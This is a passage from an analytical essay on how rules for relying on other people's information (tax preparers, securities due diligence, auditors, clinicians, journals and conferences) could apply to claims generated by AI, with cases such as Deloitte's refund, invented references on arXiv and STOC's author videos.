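|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The taxpayer and any paid preparer | The company, its top officers and most of its directors | The audit firm |
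| Record | Published law, receipts and bank statements | Contracts, minutes and accounts, but nothing for forecasts | Invoices, contracts and confirmations from banks |
| Opponent | The tax authority, if it examines the return | Investors, usually after they lose money | Nobody during the audit, but regulators and investors later |
| Who can penalize | The tax authority and courts | Courts and regulators | Regulators and courts |
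| Time | Usually months | Weeks, or only days for some large companies | Usually months |

### Whether a preparer can treat a model like a client

In the US, Treasury Circular 230 regulates people who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to eCFR's *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*, someone preparing a return "generally may rely in good faith without verification" on what the client provides. The preparer has to make reasonable inquiries only if the information appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with an important fact. If a client reports $9,000 of business travel, the preparer can enter the figure without seeing a ticket, but would have to ask about it if the client had also mentioned staying home all year.

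This is sensible for clients. They know their own affairs, and few people could afford a preparer who had to audit every customer. Clients also sign their returns under penalty of perjury, so lying is risky.

A model has no firsthand knowledge of the taxpayer's affairs and bears no consequences if it is wrong. A bigger problem is that the duty to inquire arises only when the information looks wrong. A client who is guessing may reveal it with a round number or a missing receipt, but generated text usually looks complete and consistent even when it is false. LoDuca read the *Mata* brief for flow and did not notice anything wrong. A preparer who extended the same trust to a model would seldom see a reason to inquire.

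The rule also concerns information from the client, which is mostly factual. A preparer, like a lawyer, can look up the law without the client's help.

Clients use models too. Suppose one photographs 300 receipts, has a model categorize them and sends the preparer the resulting spreadsheet. Read literally, Circular 230 lets the preparer rely on it because it came from the client. But a preparer who knows how the client made the spreadsheet also knows that the client may never have looked at the entries, and under the regulations the preparer may not ignore the implications of that knowledge. It would be reasonable to ask whether the client had checked the entries, much as Provinzino suggested in *Kohls* that lawyers ask their witnesses, and to compare some of them with card statements. The comparison could catch an invented payment, but not a family dinner that the model had labeled a business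 meal.

### Assistants and tools

Circular 230 has a separate rule for relying on other people's work. It presumes that practitioners were diligent if they used reasonable care in "engaging, supervising, training, and evaluating the person" who did it. *AI, due diligence and the new IRS*, a 2026 opinion article in Accounting Today, applies the same four steps to software. "Engaging" a tool, for example, means finding out where it gets its tax law before using it. The article warns about a regulation on reporting by certain cryptocurrency brokers, which the Treasury issued in late 2024 and Congress canceled in April 2025. A tool that still presents it as law is citing a real source that is no longer valid.

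The four steps are useful advice for buying software but a doubtful basis for the presumption. The regulation refers to a person, and The Tax Adviser notes that Circular 230 does not address reliance on tools. Accounting Today also says firms should verify every AI-generated authority against a primary source before it leaves the firm, even if the tool has passed the test, so passing would save the firm no work on citations.

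The IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners issued an alert on generative AI in June 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* says that practitioners must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces. The alert, as quoted in Larry's Tax Law's *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In*, warns that "blind reliance" on AI may be unreasonable, especially when its logic or sources are unclear. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes a firmer line, that advisers "cannot rely on GAI projections or representations without verification" (GAI is generative AI). The alert interprets the regulations without amending them, but on its reading a preparer may take a client's word and must still verify a model's output.

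Accountants also have a rule specifically for tools. Since January 2024, the tax standards of the AICPA, their main US professional body, have allowed members to "reasonably rely on tools" if they use professional judgment and care. The definition of tools includes research publications, tax software and AI. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* explains that a member should review a chatbot's logic and confirm its sources, but probably doesn't need to review a spreadsheet's standard calculations in detail. The article adds that tools might bring members no real benefit if they had to recalculate everything.

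This professional standard applies the calibrated view, basing trust in a tool on how it performs and not on good faith. The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* advises members to reconsider a tool that makes frequent errors and to match their controls to the consequences of a failure. It also advises them to prefer tools that can return "results not found". Most of the models in Demir's study were poor at giving that kind of answer.

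Taxpayers can sometimes avoid penalties by showing that they reasonably relied on a professional. Wood LLP, a tax law firm, discusses whether relying on AI could also count, and reports that the IRS's Taxpayer Advocate Service is skeptical if no professional has vetted the advice. Gray Reed (2025), another law firm, describes two Tax Court decisions about ordinary software. In *Bunney*, the court held that TurboTax is only as good as the information the user enters. In *Dealers Auto Auction*, it rejected the IRS's claim that a software malfunction can never be an excuse. Neither decision fits a chatbot well, because a chatbot can misstate the law even when the user enters all the right facts. Gray Reed leaves open whether a taxpayer can rely on an accountant who relied on AI.

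### When nobody examines the return

The IRS examines well under 1% of individual returns in a typical year, and Accounting Today reports that its staff fell from about 102,000 to 74,000 during 2025. A preparer who weighed the effort of checking against the risk of a penalty might therefore check very little. Circular 230 partly addresses this by forbidding advisers, when they give written advice, to consider the chance that a return will not be audited. This rule defines the adviser's duty well, but it does not make detection any more likely.

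A dispute in the Tax Court has an opponent. In *Clinco*, decided in 2026, a restaurant owner argued that an IRS notice was invalid because nobody had signed it by hand. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* reports that his lawyer cited four cases in support, and that Judge Mark Holmes thought AI had probably invented three of them. In its brief, the IRS had pointed out the errors, but the lawyer did not correct them and cited one of the cases again in a later table of authorities.

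Holmes warned that filing fictitious cases is "a recipe for sanctions" but imposed none. The Tax Court's equivalent of Rule 11 covers only pleadings, which set out each side's claims, so it did not apply to this lawyer's briefs. Holmes pointed instead to the ABA's conduct rules, which forbid knowingly false statements of law. *Clinco* had a signer, a record and an opponent who checked, but no rule required a reasonable inquiry for a brief.

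### Reasonable investigation under the securities laws

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 comes closest to Rule 11 in its wording. It lets investors sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling securities to the public. The company is liable no matter how careful it was. Its directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) can avoid liability by proving due diligence.

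Defendants who raise Section 11's due diligence defense must show, for most of the registration statement, that they "had, after reasonable investigation, reasonable ground to believe" it was true. For a part that rests on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, defendants other than the expert don't have to investigate and need only show that they had no reasonable ground to believe it was false, and did not believe so. Section 11 measures reasonableness by the care a prudent person would take with his or her own property.

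*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) was the first major decision on this defense. BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds to the public in 1961, the year before it went bankrupt. Its prospectus reported about $6.9 million in unfilled orders, but the correct figure was about $2.4 million. The underwriters' lawyers had asked the company's officers sensible questions and accepted the answers without reading the main contracts.

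Judge Edward McLean held that the underwriters had to make some attempt to verify what the company told them. He allowed them to rely on the audited figures for 1960, because an accounting firm, Peat Marwick, had certified them. They therefore had a good defense for that part of the document but none for the rest.

Peat Marwick could not rely on its own audit. Its accountant spent about 20 hours reviewing events at BarChris since the audit. He questioned the company but did not verify its answers. Like Schwartz when he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*, he relied on the source that needed checking.

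### Whether a known error rate is a warning sign

In 2004, Judge Denise Cote considered when underwriters must stop relying on an expert. The telephone company WorldCom had sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001. It collapsed after the discovery that it had hidden billions in expenses. It had paid other companies to use their networks and recorded those payments as investments instead of costs. The bonds' underwriters said they had relied on accounts audited by Arthur Andersen.

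Cote held that relying on an audit is not enough once there are "red flags" about its reliability. WorldCom reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on those network fees than its closest competitors did. A jury could find that this should have prompted the banks to ask why, so Cote refused to decide the issue in their favor before trial. She also held that Andersen's letters about WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures did not turn those figures into expert statements, so the banks had to investigate them even without a red flag.

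Everyone who uses a generative model now knows that it can invent sources, but that general knowledge should not count as a permanent red flag. The warning sign in *WorldCom* was a fact about one company's accounts. Everyone also knows that auditors sometimes miss fraud, and if that were a red flag, nobody could ever rely on an audit, and Congress's separate defense for expert statements would be worthless.

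A high enough error rate is evidence about the particular document. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a lawyer with a 40-citation draft should expect two or three fakes. At 0.1%, most such drafts would contain none, which is more like the background risk an investor accepts with an audit.

But the error rate matters less than whether a model can be an expert at all. Under section 11, an expert must consent in writing to the use of its work and can be sued if that work is false. This liability gives the expert a reason to be careful and gives investors someone to recover losses from. A model cannot consent or pay damages, so generated claims belong with the unaudited parts of the document, which the defendants must investigate even when nothing looks suspicious. The error rate can still affect how much investigation is reasonable.

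Section 11 also differs from Rule 11 in what it punishes. A director who investigated nothing is not liable if the document turns out to be accurate, whereas under *Garr* a lawyer who investigated nothing could be sanctioned even if the filing was accurate. Investors usually sue only after the price has fallen. By then they have a strong motive to check the document, and damages can far exceed any fine in an AI case, but it is too late to stop the sale.

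### How auditors test information

Auditors have the most developed rules for using other people's information, since much of their evidence comes from the company they are auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US public companies, sets those rules in its standard AS 1105. Auditors must consider whether evidence is relevant and reliable. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than the company's own, and an original document is more reliable than a copy.

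Auditors who use information that the company produced must not only act in good faith but also test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over both. They must also decide whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

Auditors usually test accuracy and completeness by working in opposite directions. To find invented sales, an auditor picks entries in the accounts and looks for the invoices behind them. To find missing debts, the auditor starts with outside documents, such as suppliers' bills, and looks for them in the accounts, because a debt that the company left out has no entry there to check.

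Almost all the checks that courts require for generated text go in the first direction, from the citation to the source. They catch an invented case such as *Varghese* but miss a contrary decision that the brief omits, which was Sasso's complaint about cite-checking. To find omissions, someone has to research the question separately and check whether the brief addresses what they find.

In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which software examines large sets of electronic data. The changes were due to apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, such as a bank statement, the auditor has to evaluate whether it is reliable. This includes understanding where the information came from and testing either whether the company could have altered it or the controls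 that would prevent alteration.

The board wrote the amendments with data analysis in mind, but the approach also suits generated summaries. Suppose a company gives its auditor a model's summary of 800 leases. The auditor would check some of the entries against the leases, then pick other leases from the files and check whether the summary includes them. If the auditor's own model wrote the summary, the work is the auditor's, and the firm has to document it well enough for an experienced outsider to understand what the firm did and found.

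Regulators have added guidance on AI more slowly. PCAOB staff reported in July 2024 that audit firms were using generative tools mainly for administrative work and research, and that the firms still held their people responsible for the results. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published its first guidance on AI in audits, including how firms should document their use of it. In a review published at the same time, the council found that the six largest firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that does not measure this has little basis for saying that its experience with a tool justifies checking less.

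### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

Many professional documents have no certification rule. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes people on welfare. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says the department published this "independent assurance review" on July 4, 2025. Despite its name, the review was a consulting contract, not an audit of financial statements.

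Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he alerted the media after noticing problems in Deloitte's report, according to Newsday (2025). The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte produced a corrected version in October. Fortune (2025) reports that the corrected version disclosed the use of a generative model, Azure OpenAI, and stated that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

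According to CFO Dive, the department got back just over A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000. The refund, roughly US$63,000, is well above any Rule 11 fine on Rodriguez's list, although the contract was also worth far more than most briefs. SightsIn Plus describes the refund as the contract's final installment. If so, its size reflects the payment schedule more than the seriousness of the errors or the cost of finding them.

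Only some of the five features were present. Deloitte was identifiable, its sources were easy to look up, and it had months to check them. But no opposing lawyer read the report, and the department apparently did not check the references before publishing it. The department could seek its money back as a customer, but people whose benefits the system affected had no similar remedy. The errors came to light because an outside expert happened to read the 237-page report closely.

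Deloitte's statement about its findings may well be true, since the review was mainly about an IT system that Deloitte's staff had examined. But if the conclusions stand without the invented sources, those sources never supported them. A brief that cites a fake case for a correct statement of law has the same defect, and Barksdale wants Rule 11 to cover it. A contract could cover it too, by requiring the consultant to certify that every source exists and supports the text. According to SightsIn Plus, the department indicated that future contracts might have stricter terms on AI.

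### Which reliance rule transfers best

The auditor's rule fits generated claims best. It requires a test before anyone relies on the information, so it applies even when nothing looks wrong, and it doesn't depend on the source being honest or having something to lose. The amount of testing can vary, as it can under the AICPA's standard on tools, but a long run of good results can't replace the test. The rule for tax clients fits worst because it allows reliance without a test until something looks wrong.

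The auditor's rule must be changed for citations. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts, and they often test samples. If a company has $50 million in sales, a $2,000 mistake in one invoice will not mislead anyone. But a single invented case can discredit a brief, so the signer has to check that every cited source exists and supports the claim it is cited for, and can reserve sampling for large collections such as leases or emails.

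The rule also fails when there is no record to check a claim against. A model might write that a company's sales will grow 8% next year, or that a court would probably accept a new tax argument. A signer can check the figures and authorities behind such a claim, but the conclusion is a judgment. Section 11 requires only that the person who adopts a statement had reasonable grounds for believing it, and that seems the most a signer could certify here. For that, the signer would need to work through the reasoning and be able to defend it without mentioning the model.

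Finally, inspectors can examine auditors' files even when no investor has complained. Most consultants face no such inspection, and a client that has paid for a report and published it may prefer not to learn that its sources are fake. A duty to test would help in such cases only if the contract made someone responsible for checking and the consultant had to hand over the sources with the report.

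## Whether the standard works in medicine and scientific publishing

Doctors and scientists also put their names to generated claims. A doctor often has to act before anyone can know whether a model's advice was right. A scientist usually has months to check a paper, but may have no opponent who would gain by exposing its mistakes. The five features of litigation look like this in the two fields:

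| | Medicine | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The clinician who makes the decision or signs the note | All the listed authors |
| Record | Drug labels, guidelines and test results, but often nothing that confirms the diagnosis in time | Databases of publications, though authors may keep the underlying data |
| Opponent | The patient, usually only after an injury | Reviewers and rival researchers, who may not look up references |
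| Who can penalize | Courts, licensing boards and employers | Preprint servers, journals, conferences and universities |
| Time | From seconds to days | Usually months |

### What a doctor can look up

A model that recommends a drug could be wrong about the dose, the drug's interactions with the patient's other medicines, or the diagnosis itself. A doctor can check the first two against the drug's official label in a few minutes. No reference work can confirm the diagnosis. A biopsy or scan may settle it later, but treatment sometimes has to start first, and a patient who gets better might have recovered without the drug.

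Risk scores are even harder to check. If a tool estimates someone's chance of a heart attack within ten years at 14%, neither a heart attack nor its absence would prove the tool wrong. Testing it requires following many people with that score for ten years to see whether about 14 in every 100 have a heart attack.

Doctors have little time to check even the claims they can look up. A primary care visit in the US often lasts less than 20 minutes. Checking three sources at six minutes each, the figure used earlier for a legal citation, would take almost the whole visit.

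### Where the FDA draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, 2026.

*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consulting firm Innolitics, lists the criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and support a professional's decision without replacing their judgment. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

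The FDA recommends that makers meet the last criterion by describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Tools for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the professional probably won't have time to review anything. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from well-established measurements. If the tool instead predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the rules apply.

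The FDA therefore leaves the checking to professionals only when they can realistically do it. Otherwise the maker must meet device requirements, which for many products include FDA review before sale. Rule 11 has no equivalent, since the signer owes the same duty whether or not anyone has tested the tool.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA does list AI among the methods that software makers should summarize, so Covington slightly exaggerates in calling the guidance silent on AI. But the agency doesn't explain what "the basis" of a generative model's recommendation would be. If a model displays a passage from a guideline next to its answer, the doctor can judge whether the passage supports the answer but can't see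 whether the model relied on it.

### When doctors see wrong advice

The FDA's approach assumes that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar assumption in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose the cause. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

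For some cases, the clinicians also saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation in the form of a chest X-ray that highlighted the areas that had supposedly influenced the model. Those areas were often irrelevant, which should have been a warning, but these clinicians' accuracy still fell by about 9 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, also concludes from this study that explanations did not eliminate the effect.

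Unlike that model, CORA uses a language model and cites sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built it and studied its use in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and they could change their own answers.

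Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so their patients would have been better off overall. But the researchers also looked at the 48 decisions in which a physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong:

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 8 | 15 |
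| None supported it | 23 | 2 |

These physicians had looked at the source and decided whether it supported the claim, which is roughly what *Park* requires of lawyers. They almost always resisted the wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but gave up the right answer about two-thirds of the time when they thought they saw some. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Harder questions may have made physicians less confident and more likely to see support that wasn't there. Still, a passage can be accurate and relevant without fitting the patient, just as the 30-day appeal deadline was a real rule that did not apply to someone suing a federal agency.

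Doctors do better when they can examine the evidence directly and the tool is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations. The researchers counted 12 observations in which a pathologist adopted an error and did worse as a result, which is at most one in ten of the wrong predictions. This figure isn't directly comparable with CORA's, because it includes cases that the pathologist might have got wrong anyway.

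Human review may also add less than people expect. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. If that result holds up, a patient's safety depends more on the model's quality than on the doctor's review of each answer.

### Signing a note that software drafted

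Many clinicians now use software that listens to a visit and drafts the medical note, which they then read and sign. They were in the room, which gives them an advantage over someone reading an unfamiliar brief, but that advantage fades quickly. If the draft states that the patient denied having chest pain when nobody asked about it, a doctor who reads it right after the visit may notice. After 20 more patients, the statement will look plausible because the doctor normally asks that question.

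Omissions are harder to catch. If the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the software left it out, nothing in the note would prompt the doctor to check. The doctor could catch this by reading the main points aloud to the patient before the visit ends, since the patient is the only other person who knows what was said. Keeping the recording for a while would also help, although patients may object on privacy grounds.

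In its guidance, the FDA says it doesn't plan to enforce device rules on a similar kind of drafting, in which software turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, and the radiologist reviews and finalizes it. The rules do apply if the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings. The distinction makes sense because radiologists can tell whether a summary misstates findings they wrote themselves.

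### Following or rejecting the advice

A patient who sues for malpractice in the US generally has to show that the doctor fell short of what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused an injury. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this test to AI in a 2019 article in *JAMA*. A doctor who gives standard care is usually not liable, whatever the model recommended, but one who harms a patient by following a model's advice to depart from standard care may be.

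This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. That protects patients from bad advice but also discourages doctors from following unusual advice that is right. The incentive could reverse if using a particular tool becomes standard care, because a doctor who ignored it would then have to explain why.

Jurors may not follow this logic exactly. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice about a drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not offer the same protection.

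Carelessness alone does not make a doctor liable, just as it does not make a director liable under section 11 of the Securities Act. A doctor who accepts a model's answer without thinking owes no damages if the patient is not harmed. The threat of a lawsuit may still make doctors careful, but lawsuits are weak evidence of how often doctors check a model's answers.

### Invented references in scientific papers

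Scientific references are as easy to look up as legal citations, and authors have far more time for checking than doctors do, but many evidently don't check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

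The researchers extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large publication databases, where they matched 95.1% of the references. They used a language model to remove references to nonacademic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, then searched for the remainder on Google Scholar. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They did not label individual references as fake, because any such search misses some real works.

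| Archive | Main fields | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. If the trend continued after August, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers counted only titles that don't exist, not real papers that don't support the sentences citing them. The data are also too old to show whether better models have since reduced the problem, as Charlotin thinks they have in court.

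The increase is spread across many papers. In most of the affected papers, only a small proportion of the references are invented, which suggests that authors accept the references a model gives them without looking each one up. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

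Nobody has much reason to complain about these invented references. Unlike an invented court case, an invented paper usually leads only to a reader's fruitless search. Zhao and colleagues found that when the named author is a real person, that person tends to be already prominent. The author may gain a citation without ever learning where it came from.

Journals could close much of this gap by checking every reference against a database when a paper arrives, as the researchers did for 111 million. An editor would still have to decide which of the references that no database lists to investigate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested a program that uses only the text of a reference, including the number of authors, since models tend to list too few. Given one fake and one real reference, the program would rate the fake as more suspicious about 83% of the time, even when the fake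 came from a model it had not been trained on. The program isn't nearly accurate enough to justify accusing anyone, but an editor could use it to decide which references to look up first.

### What publishers punish and what they ask for

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a stricter penalty, a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples included invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. He argued that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper".

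arXiv's test is objective, much like Rule 11's, but easier to apply. A New York judge who acts without a motion has to decide what the signer knew, whereas arXiv treats an invented reference as proof that nobody checked. A typo in a real reference should not count, because it isn't incontrovertible evidence of anything about AI.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the details to CERN Courier (2026). All co-authors are normally responsible, provided they consented to being listed. After the year is up, authors can ask to return, but arXiv may require their work to pass peer review first, typically for three submissions. Dietterich had described peer review as a requirement for every submission after the ban, with no mention of an end. For a collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and discipline whoever posted the paper. That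 resembles the way judges have divided sanctions among several lawyers, although it leaves the first decision to colleagues.

Detection is the ban's weak point. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* states the objection in its title. The ban can deter only authors who expect to be caught, and moderators are short of time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the number two years earlier, and almost 9,000 related support tickets. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap, but submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

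Journals and conferences rely more on disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to disclose their use of AI and holds the human authors responsible for the result. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, banned generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, goes further and offers a template in which authors declare, "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", and describe how they reviewed it.

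In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals and conferences should make detailed disclosure mandatory. The essay begins with its own disclosure, which lists the tasks Kretschmer gave to a model, such as finding legal precedents and helping to compile the bibliography. Disclosure doesn't verify anything, but a reviewer can use a list this specific to decide what to look at first, and would have almost nothing to go on with a general statement such as "we used AI for writing".

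### Explaining the work on video

The 2027 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is trying a different approach. Its program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The last two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

STOC allows each person to appear on at most five submissions. The organizers post all papers publicly under their authors' names, partly so that people will submit finished work they are willing to stand behind. Everyone, including reviewers, may use language models, and the organizers expect them to disclose it.

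The most unusual requirement is a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

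ICLR's template asks authors to state that they checked their work. STOC instead asks for something that is difficult to do without understanding the work. An author who can explain why a proof works has probably read it closely, whoever wrote it. Similarly, a lawyer who had not opened the cited cases would struggle to talk about them for 25 minutes.

The video is far from a complete test. Half an hour isn't enough to cover a long proof, so the author may skip the step that fails. An author could also rehearse a script that a model wrote, since nobody asks questions during the recording. Someone who is nervous on camera or less fluent in English might explain excellent work poorly. A short live conversation would be harder to fake, but scheduling 1,665 of them would take a lot of work.

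Watching the recordings is more manageable. At 25 minutes each, they come to about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if one person watches each video. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch the videos, so reviewers can save them for papers that raise doubts. Judges can already run a similar test by asking a lawyer at a hearing to explain a cited case.

### Proofs that software checks

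In mathematics, software can do nearly all the checking for one kind of claim. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel, which is not a language model, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions, even if the model that wrote the proof made many mistakes before reaching it.

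A reasonable inquiry therefore doesn't require reading the proof to know that it is valid, but someone has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. Suppose a paper announces a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualifies, the kernel will accept a trivial proof, because any such even number is 1 plus another odd number. Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. For example, its natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

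The reader also has to look for assumptions that the author added and steps that the author left unproved. Lean can list both. Checking the definitions takes more judgment, especially in advanced areas where one term depends on dozens of others. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin finished the check in Lean in July 2022. To show that their definitions meant what mathematicians intended, they also proved simple, well-known facts about the objects they had defined. An incorrect definition would probably have failed some of these tests.

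For a long proof, reading the statement and its definitions can take far less time than refereeing the whole argument. But Lean doesn't check whether the result is new or interesting, or whether the authors understand it, so someone could submit a machine-checked proof to STOC and still fail its video test.

### When someone has to test the tool first

A signer can check a claim when there is a reliable record to compare it with and enough time to do so. This is true of references, drug doses, formal statements of theorems and most of a medical note read soon after the visit. Scientists who don't look up their references could do so but lack a reason to bother. A database check at submission would give them one, because they would expect to be caught.

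A doctor can't check a diagnosis or a risk score in the same way, and an emergency leaves little time to check anything. Someone has to test the tool on many patients before doctors use it, as the FDA's rules for devices often require. It is then reasonable to expect the doctor to know whether the test included patients like the one being treated, to look for obvious conflicts between the tool's output and the patient's symptoms, and to report errors.

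Testing beforehand is not enough if the model or the patients change. The pathology model was wrong in about 2.3% of observations. If an update doubled that rate, a pathologist who saw 100 cases would expect about five errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital with 5,000 cases would expect about 230 instead of 115, which would be hard to miss, but only if the hospital recorded the model's predictions and later learned the correct diagnoses.

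Experimental science has a similar limit. Co-authors can and should confirm that the numbers in a generated draft match their data, but other researchers may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the result is true.
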